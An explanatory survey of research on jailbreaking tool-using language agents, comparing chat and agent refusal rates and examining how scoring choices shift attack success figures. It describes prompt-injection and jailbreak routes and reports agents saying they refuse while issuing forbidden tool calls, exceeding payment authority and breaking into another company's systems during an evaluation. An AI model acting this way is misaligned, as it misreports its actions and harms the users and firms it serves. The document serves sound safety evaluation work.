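# Jailbreaks of tool-using language agents, and whether their safety scores hold when the judge changes

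## Tool-using agents, jailbreaks and the scoring of attacks

A large language model produces text in response to text. In a chatbot, that text goes to a reader, so any harm depends on what the reader does next. Developers increasingly connect the same models to software that sends email, edits records, runs code and moves money. A tool-using agent is a language model that can make structured calls to outside functions like these and read the results before its next step. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a user input that gets past that training. Researchers who study jailbreaks of agents test whether a model that refuses a request in conversation also refuses it when it has the tools to carry it out. To score each test, a person or a program must review the record of the run and decide whether the attack worked.

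### From chat model to agent

The model itself need not change. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, build their agents from ordinary chat models and a set of tool descriptions, with no planning module and no memory. A tool description gives a function's name, a line or two on what it does, and the arguments it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, explains that these descriptions go into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, in a syntax the model already knows from training. After that the exchange runs in a loop:

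1. The application sends the model the user's request and the tool descriptions.
2. The model returns a tool call, which names a function and supplies its arguments.
3. The application runs the function with those arguments.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came before.
5. The model returns a final answer or more tool calls, and in the latter case the application goes back to running functions.

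The model writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out on, for example, the mail server or the ledger. An agent can therefore do harm only if the model writes the request and the software executes it.

Researchers use the word "agent" for systems that differ widely in complexity. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-stage loop that adds retrieval, planning and a final check of the agent's own output. It also describes simple tool-calling agents, which skip several of these stages. Test set-ups vary too. Gupta and colleagues record the calls a model emits without executing them, so their loop stops at the second step. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) feeds the results of simulated tools back to the model until it finishes a task that takes several calls.

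Tools make jailbreaks more serious mainly because an agent's actions are hard to undo. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that a filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but not an email the agent has already sent.

### Refusal training

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, while turning it from a text predictor into an assistant. In outline, they give the model a harmful request, collect several answers, and have people or another model rate them. The raters score refusals higher than answers that help, and the training algorithm then makes refusals more likely. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, say this training targets instructions that are malicious, dangerous, illegal or unethical, or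 that break a provider's terms of use.

The ratings usually apply to written answers, as does most safety testing. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, cite a survey of 210 safety benchmarks in which the overwhelming majority evaluate text and none scores a text refusal and a tool call together. This is probably partly because tool calls take more work to test. A rater can judge a written answer on its own, but can judge a tool call only within an environment of functions, records and rules, which somebody has to build first.

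Evidence is mixed on whether refusal learned in text carries over to tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which small open models received refusal training in plain text and then harmful requests with a retrieval tool available. For three combinations of model and training recipe, the training carried over to the tool call and left the tested harmless behaviour intact. Among the models that failed, Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated tool-call tokens, while Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool on harmless requests. The experiment used a single random seed, so the three successes are weak evidence, but they suggest that a gap between refusing in text and refusing in tool calls is not inevitable.

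Some newer work trains agents to refuse during tool use. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) makes refusal an explicit option for the agent and trains the agent on Agent-SafetyBench, which has 349 simulated environments and about 2,000 tasks. A language model judge compares two runs of the same task and picks the safer one, and its choice becomes the training signal. Any bias in the judge would therefore affect the agent's behaviour as well as its score.

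### A bank transfer without its ticket

In an invented example, a bank requires an approval ticket, a reference showing that a manager has signed off, for every outgoing transfer. An employee asks the bank's AI assistant to send $40,000 to an outside account today and skip the ticket. The example draws on the work of Gupta and colleagues, whose finance tools include a function that starts wire transfers and whose scoring rules include a check for missing approval tickets.

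In the chat version of the case, the assistant has no tools. It can decline or explain how someone might get the money out without a ticket, but neither response moves any money.

In the tool-call form, the assistant's context also contains the description of a transfer function with fields for the amount, the recipient and the ticket. The model might now emit this:

`initiate_wire_transfer(amount=40000, recipient="outside account", approval_ticket="")`

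The empty quotation marks at the end make the call harmful. A forbidden-action rule, which is a deterministic test on a call's name and arguments, can detect this. Gupta and colleagues' rule fires when the ticket field is absent, is empty, or contains a claimed bypass instead of an authorisation.

The transcript is the full record of the run. In this example, it would contain the system message with the tool description, the employee's request, the call above, the result from the bank's software (such as a confirmation that the transfer has gone out) and the assistant's final answer. Suppose the final answer reads, "I can't send a transfer without an approval ticket."

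Similar runs do occur. Gupta and colleagues print one in which Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was asked to retrieve a patient's full record quietly and without an access request. The model declined in its text, citing privacy law, but the tool call logged for the same turn retrieved the record, with the option for protected health information switched on. In another run, the same model wrote that it had only simulated a search for a privileged legal file and would not actually execute it, but the log contains the real call.

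### Jailbreaks, injections and harm nobody asked for

The same transfer call can come about in several ways, and they differ in who wanted it.

If the employee asks for the transfer without a ticket, that is a plain harmful request, and a model that complies has failed without anyone attacking it. Andriushchenko and colleagues found leading models "surprisingly compliant" with openly malicious agent tasks even without a jailbreak.

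A jailbreak adds something to a request to get past the model's refusal, such as a false claim that the employee holds override rights. A model that resists plain requests may not resist jailbreaks, so *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures resistance to each separately. Kumar and colleagues use "attack success rate" for both jailbreaks and requests with no attack, so readers have to check which one a given figure describes.

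In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. For example, an employee asks the assistant to summarize an invoice, hidden text in the invoice tells the assistant to pay a different account, and the assistant pays. Mia and colleagues still count an injection as a jailbreak if it bypasses an explicit safety policy, whoever planted it. Their definition makes sense for a study of attack routes, but it groups together cases that need different remedies. Refusing the request is the right response when the user is attempting a jailbreak, but it doesn't help a user who made a harmless request and is the victim of an injection.

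An agent can also do harm that no attacker asked for. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four current models simulated banking work in which certain payments need approval through a review queue. Nobody tried to trick the models. On nine audited tasks, Gemini 4 Argon broke the approval rule in 17 of the 64 runs in which it made such a payment, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. In one run, Gemini read that its revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when it had authority for only $43,650. Most of the violations were payments with no approval at all, but some were less serious, including five by Sol that were $20.47 below the approved amount. In a larger incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn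 of the safety organisation Apollo Research told The Indian Express the following month that "it was not intended" and that no human was in the loop.

A forbidden-action rule cannot separate these cases because it checks only the call. For some purposes that is an advantage. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes two real losses. In one, an attacker hid a transfer instruction in a Morse-code message and got about $150,000 in tokens out of a wallet belonging to Grok, xAI's model. In the other, a stranger asked the agent Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and it sent tokens worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, reportedly by mistake. An insurer can check both payments against a spending cap or a list of permitted recipients without determining why the agent paid. A researcher who wants to know whether a jailbreak worked also needs the rest of the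 transcript, since only the messages show what the user asked for and how.

### Saying no and doing nothing

An evaluator is whatever decides whether an attack succeeded: a person, a rule, a trained classifier or a language model. Suppose that two evaluators receive the bank transcript. One reads the final answer, finds a refusal and records a failed attack. The other applies the forbidden-action rule, finds the empty ticket field and records a success. Each is right about the part of the transcript it examined. "It said no" is a finding about the text and "it did nothing" is a finding about the calls, and all four combinations are possible:

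| | No forbidden call | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| **Text refuses** | The assistant declines and no money moves | The assistant declines and the transfer goes out |
| **Text does not refuse** | The assistant asks for the account number and stops | The assistant confirms the transfer |

Cartagena and Teixeira built their benchmark around the top right cell. They score each run's text and calls separately, and count the runs in which the text contains a refusal and no leaked personal data but the model still attempts a forbidden call. They warn that a count of zero does not prove that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses also scores zero.

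The bottom left cell is also hard to interpret. A model may make no forbidden call because it recognised the harm, or because it rarely uses tools at all. Gupta and colleagues found that Command R 7B, a small model from the company Cohere, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Its rate of unsafe calls was low largely because it rarely called any tool.

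Evaluators also judge the text at different points in a run. Cartagena and Teixeira take the text verdict from the final answer, after all tool calls have ended. Andriushchenko and colleagues search every message for a refusal, because they noticed that a model sometimes refuses only after running several tools. An attempted tool call may also fail. If the bank's software rejects any transfer with an empty ticket field, no money moves, but the model has behaved just as it would have if the transfer had gone through. Cartagena and Teixeira count the attempt, which is sensible for judging a model. An evaluation of the bank's whole system would need to check whether the money moved.

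### Attack success rate and the two questions

The attack success rate is the number of successes an evaluator counts, divided by the number of tries. A try can mean a single attempt or a behaviour, which is one harmful task regardless of how it is worded. For example, if a tester makes five attempts at each of ten behaviours, and exactly one attempt per behaviour works, the rate is 20% by attempts and 100% by behaviours.

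The count of successes depends on the evaluator in the same way. On a hundred transcripts like the one from the bank, an evaluator that reads final answers would report 0%, and the forbidden-action rule would report 100%. Real disagreements are usually smaller. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluators and found that their agreement with human labels varied substantially, even when they ran on the same underlying model. Kumar and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, by hand and found errors in both directions, which they considered too small to change their main result.

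Small grading errors can still change which model ranks first when scores are close. Rupawalla had two models grade the same saved runs of the multi-turn banking tasks, and they agreed on 96.4% of the individual criteria. Opus 5.5 had the highest average score when Sol graded, but Gemini led by 0.005 when Opus graded. The models were too close for either ranking to mean much.

This section asks whether agents are easier to jailbreak than the chat models inside them, and whether the answer depends on which evaluator scores the attacks. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o pursued 12 of 100 harmful behaviours as a chatbot and 74 as a browser agent. These figures suggest that agents are easier to jailbreak, although they come from plain requests and a 2024 model. Chat tests and agent tests also often use different evaluators, which judge a written answer in one and a series of actions in the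 other. If a new evaluator lowered the agent's rate on the same transcripts and left the chatbot's unchanged, some of the apparent gap would have come from the scoring.

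## How much less agents refuse than chat models

In most direct comparisons, a model refuses fewer harmful requests as an agent than it does in chat. The difference was 62 percentage points for one model and about 10 or less for several others, and in one case the agent did less harm than the chatbot. Some of the difference comes from how researchers worded and scored the chat and agent versions.

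### Browser agents

GPT-4o showed 12 harmful behaviours as a chatbot and 74 as a browser agent on BrowserART, a suite of 100 harmful tasks that Kumar and colleagues released in October 2024. Each task has a chat version and a browser version, which keeps the meaning of the chat request and adds only what an agent would need to act on it, such as an address to send a message to. GPT-4o also judged the chat replies and 90 of the browser tasks, and the researchers scored the other ten by counting actions, such as login attempts. This comparison is cleaner than some later ones because the evaluator was nearly the same for both versions, although the judge read a reply in chat and typed text or a list of actions in the browser.

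GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo were unusual. The GPT-4-turbo agent attempted 67 of the behaviours, but no other agent attempted more than 25. Refusal dropped least for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Their agents attempted 11 and 10 behaviours, so their refusal rates could have been at most 11 and 10 points lower than in chat.

The version published the following year, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), added a condition in which the chat models had dummy tools. The models refused about as often with the tools as they did without them, so tools alone did not explain the drop in refusals.

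The researchers also tried four existing jailbreak methods on the requests each agent had refused. Either the plain request or at least one of the four attacks worked for 100 behaviours with GPT-4o, 75 with Llama and 41 with Opus. Llama's agent had refused more plain requests than any other, so a small gap between chat and agent refusals on plain requests did not guarantee resistance to attack. These totals cover only agents and give each behaviour up to five chances to succeed, so they are not comparable with the chat figure of 12.

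Shahriar and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which a model refused every malicious task when used on its own but failed to refuse 46.6% of them when run as a web agent.

### Coding agents

The average gap is smaller for coding agents. Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, introduced JAWS-Bench, a suite of malicious programming tasks. They gave seven models openly malicious requests with and without OpenHands, an open-source agent that plans, edits files and runs commands. These are the attack success rates:

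| Model | Without agent | With agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 15.0% | 0.44 |
| o1 | 10.0% | 18.8% | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 63.8% | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.3% | 26.3% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Large | 32.4% | 57.5% | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.8% | 60.0% | 1.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 72.5% | 2.07 |

Saha and colleagues summarize this as a 1.6-fold increase, which is the mean of the seven ratios and so gives a lot of weight to models that started low. The percentages imply roughly 80 requests, so o1's ratio of 1.88 comes from about seven extra successes. The average rate rose from 31% to 45%, a 1.4-fold increase.

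GPT-4.1 is the exception, but the agent probably didn't make it more cautious. Inside OpenHands it agreed to help in about 35% of cases, close to the attack success rate without the agent. However, it often stopped to ask for clarification, and nobody was there to answer in the fully automated set-up. It then wrote no harmful files, so the attack failed. GPT-4.1 also did worse in another agent framework, SWE-agent, where attacks succeeded 28.8% of the time.

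When a model refuses a request, OpenHands automatically sends a message telling it to continue. Saha and colleagues found that models often then recast the request as demonstration or teaching code and wrote it. They describe no such message in the chat runs. A fairer comparison would send it there too, since a chat model might also comply if told to continue after refusing.

For six of the seven models, changing the wording of requests made a bigger difference than running the model inside an agent. When requests described the malicious program without using openly malicious terms, o1's success rate inside OpenHands rose from 19% to 65%, and GPT-4.1's from 15% to 49%. Wording could therefore affect the result of any comparison in which the chat and agent versions use different words.

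JAWS-Bench also asks agents to finish partly written malicious code. For the six models tested in all three settings, the average attack success rate was 54% in an empty folder, 71% with one unfinished file and 74% with an unfinished project of several files. GPT-4.1's rates were 32%, 88% and 91%. These settings have no chat version, so the results show how much an agent's refusals depend on its task, but not how they compare with a chat model's. The agents produced harmful programs that ran to completion in only 28% of cases in the empty folder, 4% with one file and 31% with several.

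### Refusals followed by forbidden calls

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026. Each of six regulated fields had seven scenarios, five with a jailbreak and two with a plain request. With a neutral system message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a forbidden tool call in 20% of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 67% to 79%.

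Some models often attempted a forbidden call even in runs where they refused in text. When the system message encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. Claude did so in 7% of its text refusals under the same message. With a system message that stressed authorisation and privacy, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

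These numbers do not measure a gap between chat and agents. Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as posing each request once in plain chat and once with tools, but Cartagena and Teixeira gave the models tools in every run and took both verdicts from the same transcript. The tool calls also come before the final answer, so a model might have looked up a record, recognised the problem and then declined to share it. That is still a forbidden lookup, but it is milder than announcing a refusal and then carrying out the request. Under the safety-focused message, 219 runs had both a text refusal and a forbidden call, and 167 of them contained only one such call, which fits either explanation.

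Claude's low rate mostly reflects how seldom it used tools. It made no tool call in 74% of runs under the neutral message, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that the models are similarly unsafe once they use tools, but their scoring rules partly guarantee this. In most of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden, whatever its arguments, so a model that calls such a tool has little chance of being scored as safe. Declining to call the tool may be the right decision, but Claude gets no credit for it when runs without tool calls are excluded.

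### The same request with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues measure the gap by giving a model the same 384 harmful requests in three forms: in plain chat, with tools and an ordinary prompt, and with tools and a prompt that adds jailbreak-style pressure. They call the three runs of each request a matched triple. The requests cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and range from direct demands to role-play and instructions written in the format of a tool call. Another 384 triples contain benign requests.

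Their main measure, conditioned divergence, leaves out every request that the model did not refuse in chat. For either of the two tool settings, the formula is:

`conditioned divergence = triples refused in chat with an unsafe tool call / all triples refused in chat`

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 requests (75.3%) in chat. With tools and an ordinary prompt, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289 requests, a conditioned divergence of 0.519.

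The published rates also let us work out what happened to the requests each model did not refuse in chat. Qwen made unsafe calls on 209 requests in total, including 59 of the 95 it did not refuse in chat. The table gives the same calculation for all five models, with counts rounded to whole triples. The last column shows the divergence under jailbreak-style pressure.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat | Divergence under pressure |
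|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 150 (52%) | 59 of 95 (62%) | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 167 | 48 (29%) | 88 of 217 (41%) | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 292 | 67 (23%) | 44 of 92 (48%) | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 243 | 32 (13%) | 34 of 141 (24%) | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 256 | 25 (10%) | 18 of 128 (14%) | 10% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call if it had refused the same request in chat, so refusal training carried over to some extent. It carried over best in Llama, which made unsafe calls about half as often for requests it had refused as for the others. In Qwen, the difference was small, and knowing that it had refused a request in chat barely helped predict what it would do with tools.

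The overall refusal rate in chat was an equally poor predictor of divergence. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. In ASTRA, a test of 13 models, resistance to general jailbreaks also did not predict resistance in agent scenarios. Model size did not explain the differences between Gupta and colleagues' five models either.

Jailbreak-style pressure added little. It raised divergence by 14 points for Qwen and 6 for Mistral, left Llama and Command R unchanged, and slightly lowered it for Gemma. Most of the unsafe calls therefore don't require a jailbreak, at least in these models.

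Llama's figures may be unreliable, because its unsafe-call rate is 29% in the main results but 45% to 61% in the baseline runs for later experiments in the same paper. Those experiments use subsets of the requests, but the other four models' rates stay much closer to their main results, and Gupta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. If the higher rates are right, Llama's divergence is probably well above 23%.

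### Models that seldom call tools

Command R has the lowest divergence, but because it seldom calls tools, its score could reflect weak tool use and not good judgement. One way to separate the two is to compare how often a model calls tools on harmful and benign requests. Gupta and colleagues report both rates in the baseline runs for one of their later experiments:

| Model | Any tool call, harmful requests | Any tool call, benign requests |
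|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 61% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 39% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 39% |
| Command R 7B | 12% | 42% |

Command R uses tools less than most of the others, even when the request is harmless. But it is more than three times as likely to call a tool on a benign request as on a harmful one, whereas Qwen calls tools at nearly the same rate on both. So Command R's low divergence probably reflects some sensitivity to harm as well as a generally low rate of tool use. However, the benign requests may simply suit the tools better, which would produce some difference even if harmfulness had no effect.

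### How much the system message changes

The main divergence figures pool three system messages: a neutral one, one with safety reminders and one that encourages efficient tool use. Separating them changes the picture considerably for some models:

| Model | Neutral | Safety reminders | Encourages tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
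| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Safety reminders almost eliminated Gemma's divergence and cut Llama's by more than two-thirds, but reduced Mistral's very little. The pooled figures therefore understate the gap for Gemma and Llama in deployments without safety instructions. Encouraging tool use roughly doubled divergence for Mistral and Command R but lowered it for the other three models.

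Other experiments found similar benefits from safety instructions. Cartagena and Teixeira's safety-focused message cut GPT-5.2's rate of forbidden calls from 69% to 27%, and all five other models improved too. Saha and colleagues told coding agents to check the request and the existing files for possible harm before starting. On unfinished malicious projects, this cut the rate at which agents agreed to help by 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models tested, but barely affected Qwen3-235B. Developers can therefore remove a good part of the problem in many models with little effort, but would have to test each model to know how much.

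### Whether tools cause the gap

The chat and tool runs differ in more than the presence of tools, so the experiment does not quite show that giving Qwen tools removed 52% of its refusals.

The chat and tool runs were scored by different evaluators. Claude Opus 5 decided which chat replies were refusals, while 20 forbidden-action rules checked the tool calls. If Claude mistook a helpful reply for a refusal, the request would wrongly enter the calculation, and an unsafe call would then count as divergence. The rules also wrongly flag between 1.4% and 3.4% of benign runs, which is far too little to explain Qwen's result but not negligible compared with Command R's 10%. Their error rate on harmful requests could be higher, because some rules match words such as "bypass" in a call's arguments, and a model might copy such a word from the user's request into a harmless search. The rules can also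 miss harmful help, because they count a run as safe if the model explains in text how to evade a control but makes no call. Scoring both runs with one evaluator that checks for harmful help of any kind would show how much these differences matter.

The tool prompts also name a particular tool and ask the model to use it, while the chat prompts never mention tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of this wording. The results on coding agents suggest that wording alone can have a large effect. But when Cartagena and Teixeira compared prompts that named the tools with prompts that only described the goal, they found a significant difference for just one of six models (GPT-5.2, 10 points). So naming the tool is probably not the whole explanation, though the chat and tool prompts may differ in other ways. Running both wordings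 with and without tools could separate the effects of tools and wording. If tools are responsible, unsafe behaviour should rise when they are added and the wording stays the same.

A less obvious problem is that a model may, by chance, refuse a request on one run and accept it on the next. Conditioned divergence includes only requests that the model refused once, and some of them would get a different answer on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. If a model refuses every request with probability 0.75, independently on each run, then in a second chat run it would, on average, not refuse a quarter of the requests it refused in the first. If it always refuses the same three-quarters of requests, it would repeat every refusal in the second run.

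These two cases are the extremes. If p is the probability that the model refuses a given request, and E[ ] is the average over requests, the expected share of refusals that a second run fails to repeat is 1 − E[p²]/E[p]. Since E[p²] is at least E[p]², this share is at most 1 − E[p], the model's ordinary non-refusal rate. This maximum is 25% for Qwen, 24% for Llama, 33% for Command R, 37% for Gemma and 57% for Mistral. Only Qwen's divergence is above its maximum, though Llama's is just below its own.

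The other four gaps are not necessarily noise. Chance probably contributes much less than the ceiling, which assumes that a model has the same probability of refusing every request. That is very unlikely, and a failure to refuse would not always lead to an unsafe call. But Gupta and colleagues report no repeated chat runs, so the contribution of chance is unknown, and even a modest amount would matter for the models with a divergence near 10%.

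A simple control would be to give each model the chat version twice and count how often it refuses the first time and complies the second. Rewording the prompt for the second run would be better, because it would also capture the effect of small changes in wording. Gupta and colleagues already have original and reworded versions of their requests, so they could estimate this from runs they have done. The same judge could score both runs, and any divergence between chat and agent responses above that baseline would be much better evidence that the tool setting itself weakens refusal.

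### Whether the gap has narrowed in newer models

The evidence for a gap comes mostly from older or smaller models. BrowserART's figures are from 2024, JAWS-Bench's main comparison uses models up to GPT-4.1, and Gupta and colleagues' five open models have at most 70 billion parameters. Cartagena and Teixeira tested more recent models, but most of the developers have since released successors, and the tests had no chat version. Rupawalla tested four current frontier models in a simulated bank, but measured whether they follow approval rules during legitimate work, not whether they refuse malicious requests.

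None of these studies tests a current frontier model on the same harmful requests with and without tools, so they cannot show whether the gap has narrowed. The older results don't support a confident guess either, because the gap varied so much between models of the same period. Browser agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both leading models in 2024, attempted 74 and 11 of the same 100 behaviours, respectively.

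Developers often publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A refusal rate for malicious agent tasks is not enough to measure the gap between agent and chat refusals, which also requires the chat refusal rate for the same tasks under comparable scoring. A model that refused 95% of malicious agent tasks would have a 5-point gap if it refused all of them in chat, but no gap if it refused 95% there too.

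## Which parts of an agent lower refusal

A chat model turned into an agent usually gets a new system message describing its role, descriptions of its tools and an instruction to use them. It may also work over many steps and reread a growing record of what it has done. If it then refuses less often, any of these changes could be responsible.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) compared text-only and tool-enabled runs of two models under the same prompts and rules, using 1,500 generated financial scenarios. Both models followed the rules perfectly in text, but with tools their violation rates reached 85%. The effect is large, but the tool-enabled models could both see the tools and use them, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

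Researchers can find which parts of an agent lower refusal by running an ablation, in which they add or remove one part at a time, keep the rest fixed, and see where refusal changes. The order matters because some parts only work in combination. For example, an instruction to use tools cannot produce a tool call if the model has no tools.

### From chat to tool calls in five conditions

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, ran an ablation of this kind at KU Leuven in Belgium. They gave harmful AgentHarm requests to eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The text of each request stayed the same, while the system message, the tools and a closing line after the request varied:

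1. In the chat reference, the system message says only that the model is a helpful assistant, and the closing line asks for an answer in plain prose. The model has no tools.
2. Agentic framing changes the system message. It now describes an autonomous assistant whose tools carry out real actions, and tells the model to issue tool calls where it can. The model still has no tools.
3. The first form of tool exposure adds descriptions of seven general tools, such as sending email and running code, and of the functions needed for the harmful task. The system message no longer tells the model to issue calls, and the closing line still asks for prose.
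4. The second form of tool exposure is the same, except that the system message again tells the model to issue calls.
5. In the tool-action condition, the closing line tells the model to carry out the request with its tools.

The researchers averaged over three wordings of the closing line and took eight samples of each. These are the refusal rates for three of the models:

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B |
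|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reference | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Agentic framing, no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Tools visible, no call instruction | 55.1% | 81.1% | 87.1% |
| Tools visible, call instruction | 39.5% | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Tool action | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

The three models are within about 3 points of each other in chat and 68 points apart in the tool-action condition.

Framing alone had little effect on refusal, changing it by between −2 and +8 points across all eight models. The two largest changes, for Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, were increases. Making the tools visible lowered refusal in every model, by 6 to 39 points, even though the closing line was still a request for prose. Restoring the call instruction lowered refusal by another 2 to 16 points, and the explicit request to act lowered it by another 3 to 44.

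### How much of the drop comes from the scoring

The scoring method changes when tools are added. In the first two conditions, the judge model Qwen3Guard classified each reply as a refusal or not. In the other three, a program checked whether the model had called a function that AgentHarm lists for the task.

This could bias the result in either direction. A model that followed the closing line and wrote out harmful help in prose would pass the program's check, so the true drop could be larger. But the functions listed for one task include an ordinary hotel search, so a model could also fail the check before doing anything harmful. In a separate multi-step test on a larger set of requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 32% of the time by the end, compared with 8% after a single response. For each of the other seven models, the two rates differed by about 7 points or less.

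A bigger concern is that AgentHarm requests call for actions that a chat model without tools cannot perform. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested benign requests, and their breakdown implies that the models declined between 30% and 82% of these in the chat reference, often because they lacked the tools. Refusal of harmful requests may therefore drop partly because models with tools no longer have to say they are unable to help.

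This matters most for Llama-3.1-8B, which mentioned harm in only 29% of its chat replies to harmful requests and declined without giving a reason in 65%. Its 84-point drop probably overstates how much caution it lost. This matters much less for Qwen3-8B, which mentioned harm in 96% of its replies. Its refusal rate still fell from 97% in chat to 79% when the tools became visible, and to 54% when it was told to use them, so inability doesn't explain the whole effect.

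A smaller experiment used 250 scenarios where a user asks the model to send someone's private information to a person who should not have it. The system message, which forbids such disclosures, was the same with and without tools. With tools, refusal fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 84% to 1% for Qwen3-32B and from 56% to 48% for Gemma-4-12B. The drop therefore isn't specific to AgentHarm's requests or to a change of system message, although the scoring problems could affect this experiment too.

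### Whether the model is just following instructions

Refusal can fall even when an agent is not told to call its tools. The best evidence comes from the tool-exposure conditions. When the system message contained no call instruction and the closing line asked for prose, Llama-3.1-8B still called one of the listed functions in 45% of runs, Qwen3-32B in 19% and Gemma-4-12B in 13%.

Instructions still account for much of the drop in refusal. Tool exposure without the call instruction produced from 23% of the final drop (Qwen3-32B) to 62% (Llama-3.1-70B). With the call instruction, the range was 35% to 88%. Most of Qwen3-32B's drop came from instructions to use the tools.

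Even without the call instruction, the system message encourages the model to use the tools by describing them as "the means by which you accomplish tasks". The small effect of agentic framing doesn't show that this wording is harmless, because the framing was tested on a model that had no tools to use. A cleaner test would show the tools to a model whose system message says only that it is a helpful assistant.

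Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, also found that tool descriptions matter more than the model's assigned role. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent. They then added a role description, tool-use instructions and tool descriptions, in that order, to the prompts of three small open models, and measured at each step how well the models' internal activations separated harmful requests from benign ones. Adding the tool descriptions reduced this separation the most in all three models. Padding a chat prompt to the same length reduced it much less.

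The format of the descriptions seems to be the main cause. Developers usually write them in JSON, a structured format with nested fields for each argument. Rewriting them as plain text recovered most of the lost separation. Replacing the words with meaningless ones while keeping the format recovered little or none. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use may teach models to treat this format as a cue to act.

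They turned the finding into a safeguard. The model first judges the request with the tools described in plain text, and gets the tools in the usual format only if it considers the request safe. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 24% to 71%. They also tested a safety check that kept the usual format, and found that the check alone did not account for the gain.

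### Goals, steps and records in a web agent

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied parts of an agent that the KU Leuven conditions leave out. They started with GPT-4o as a chat model and added components of the OpenHands web agent until they had the complete system. They ran each of ten harmful requests three times in every set-up and relied mainly on human judges.

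Research on web agents identifies three factors that lower refusal. The first is where the user's goal appears. Agents often copy it into the system message so that it remains available over many steps, but safety training mostly deals with requests in the user's message. The second is generating actions step by step, since a single click or line of text may look harmless even when the overall plan would not. The third is the event stream, a running record of past actions and web pages, which lets the agent revise its approach and may lead it to try something it first rejected.

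| Set-up | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 100% |
| Goal also in the system message | 93% |
| Goal in the system message, all actions planned at once | 83% |
| Goal in the system message, actions generated step by step | 73% |
| Complete agent, with the event stream | 53% |

The complete agent carried on without any refusal in 14 of 30 runs, which is the 46.6% failure rate mentioned earlier. It finished the harmful task in only 10 of the 30 runs (33%).

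Two further changes had different effects on refusals and on completed harmful tasks. The agent normally rewords the user's goal before acting on it. Without this step, clear refusals rose from 53% to 67%, but the share of harmful tasks it completed stayed the same. Moving the agent from mock-up websites to real ones cut clear refusals to 10%, but it completed only 3% of the harmful tasks, probably because real pages are harder to navigate. In 23% of the runs on real sites, it voiced a refusal at some point but acted anyway.

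The sample is too small to rank the three factors. Putting the goal in the system message changed two runs out of 30. Planning all at once and going step by step differed by three runs, which could all have come from one request. The event stream added six runs without a refusal, but only two more with a workable harmful plan. The overall change, from no failures to 14, is much harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from one 2024 model and ten requests.

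### Where the two ablations agree

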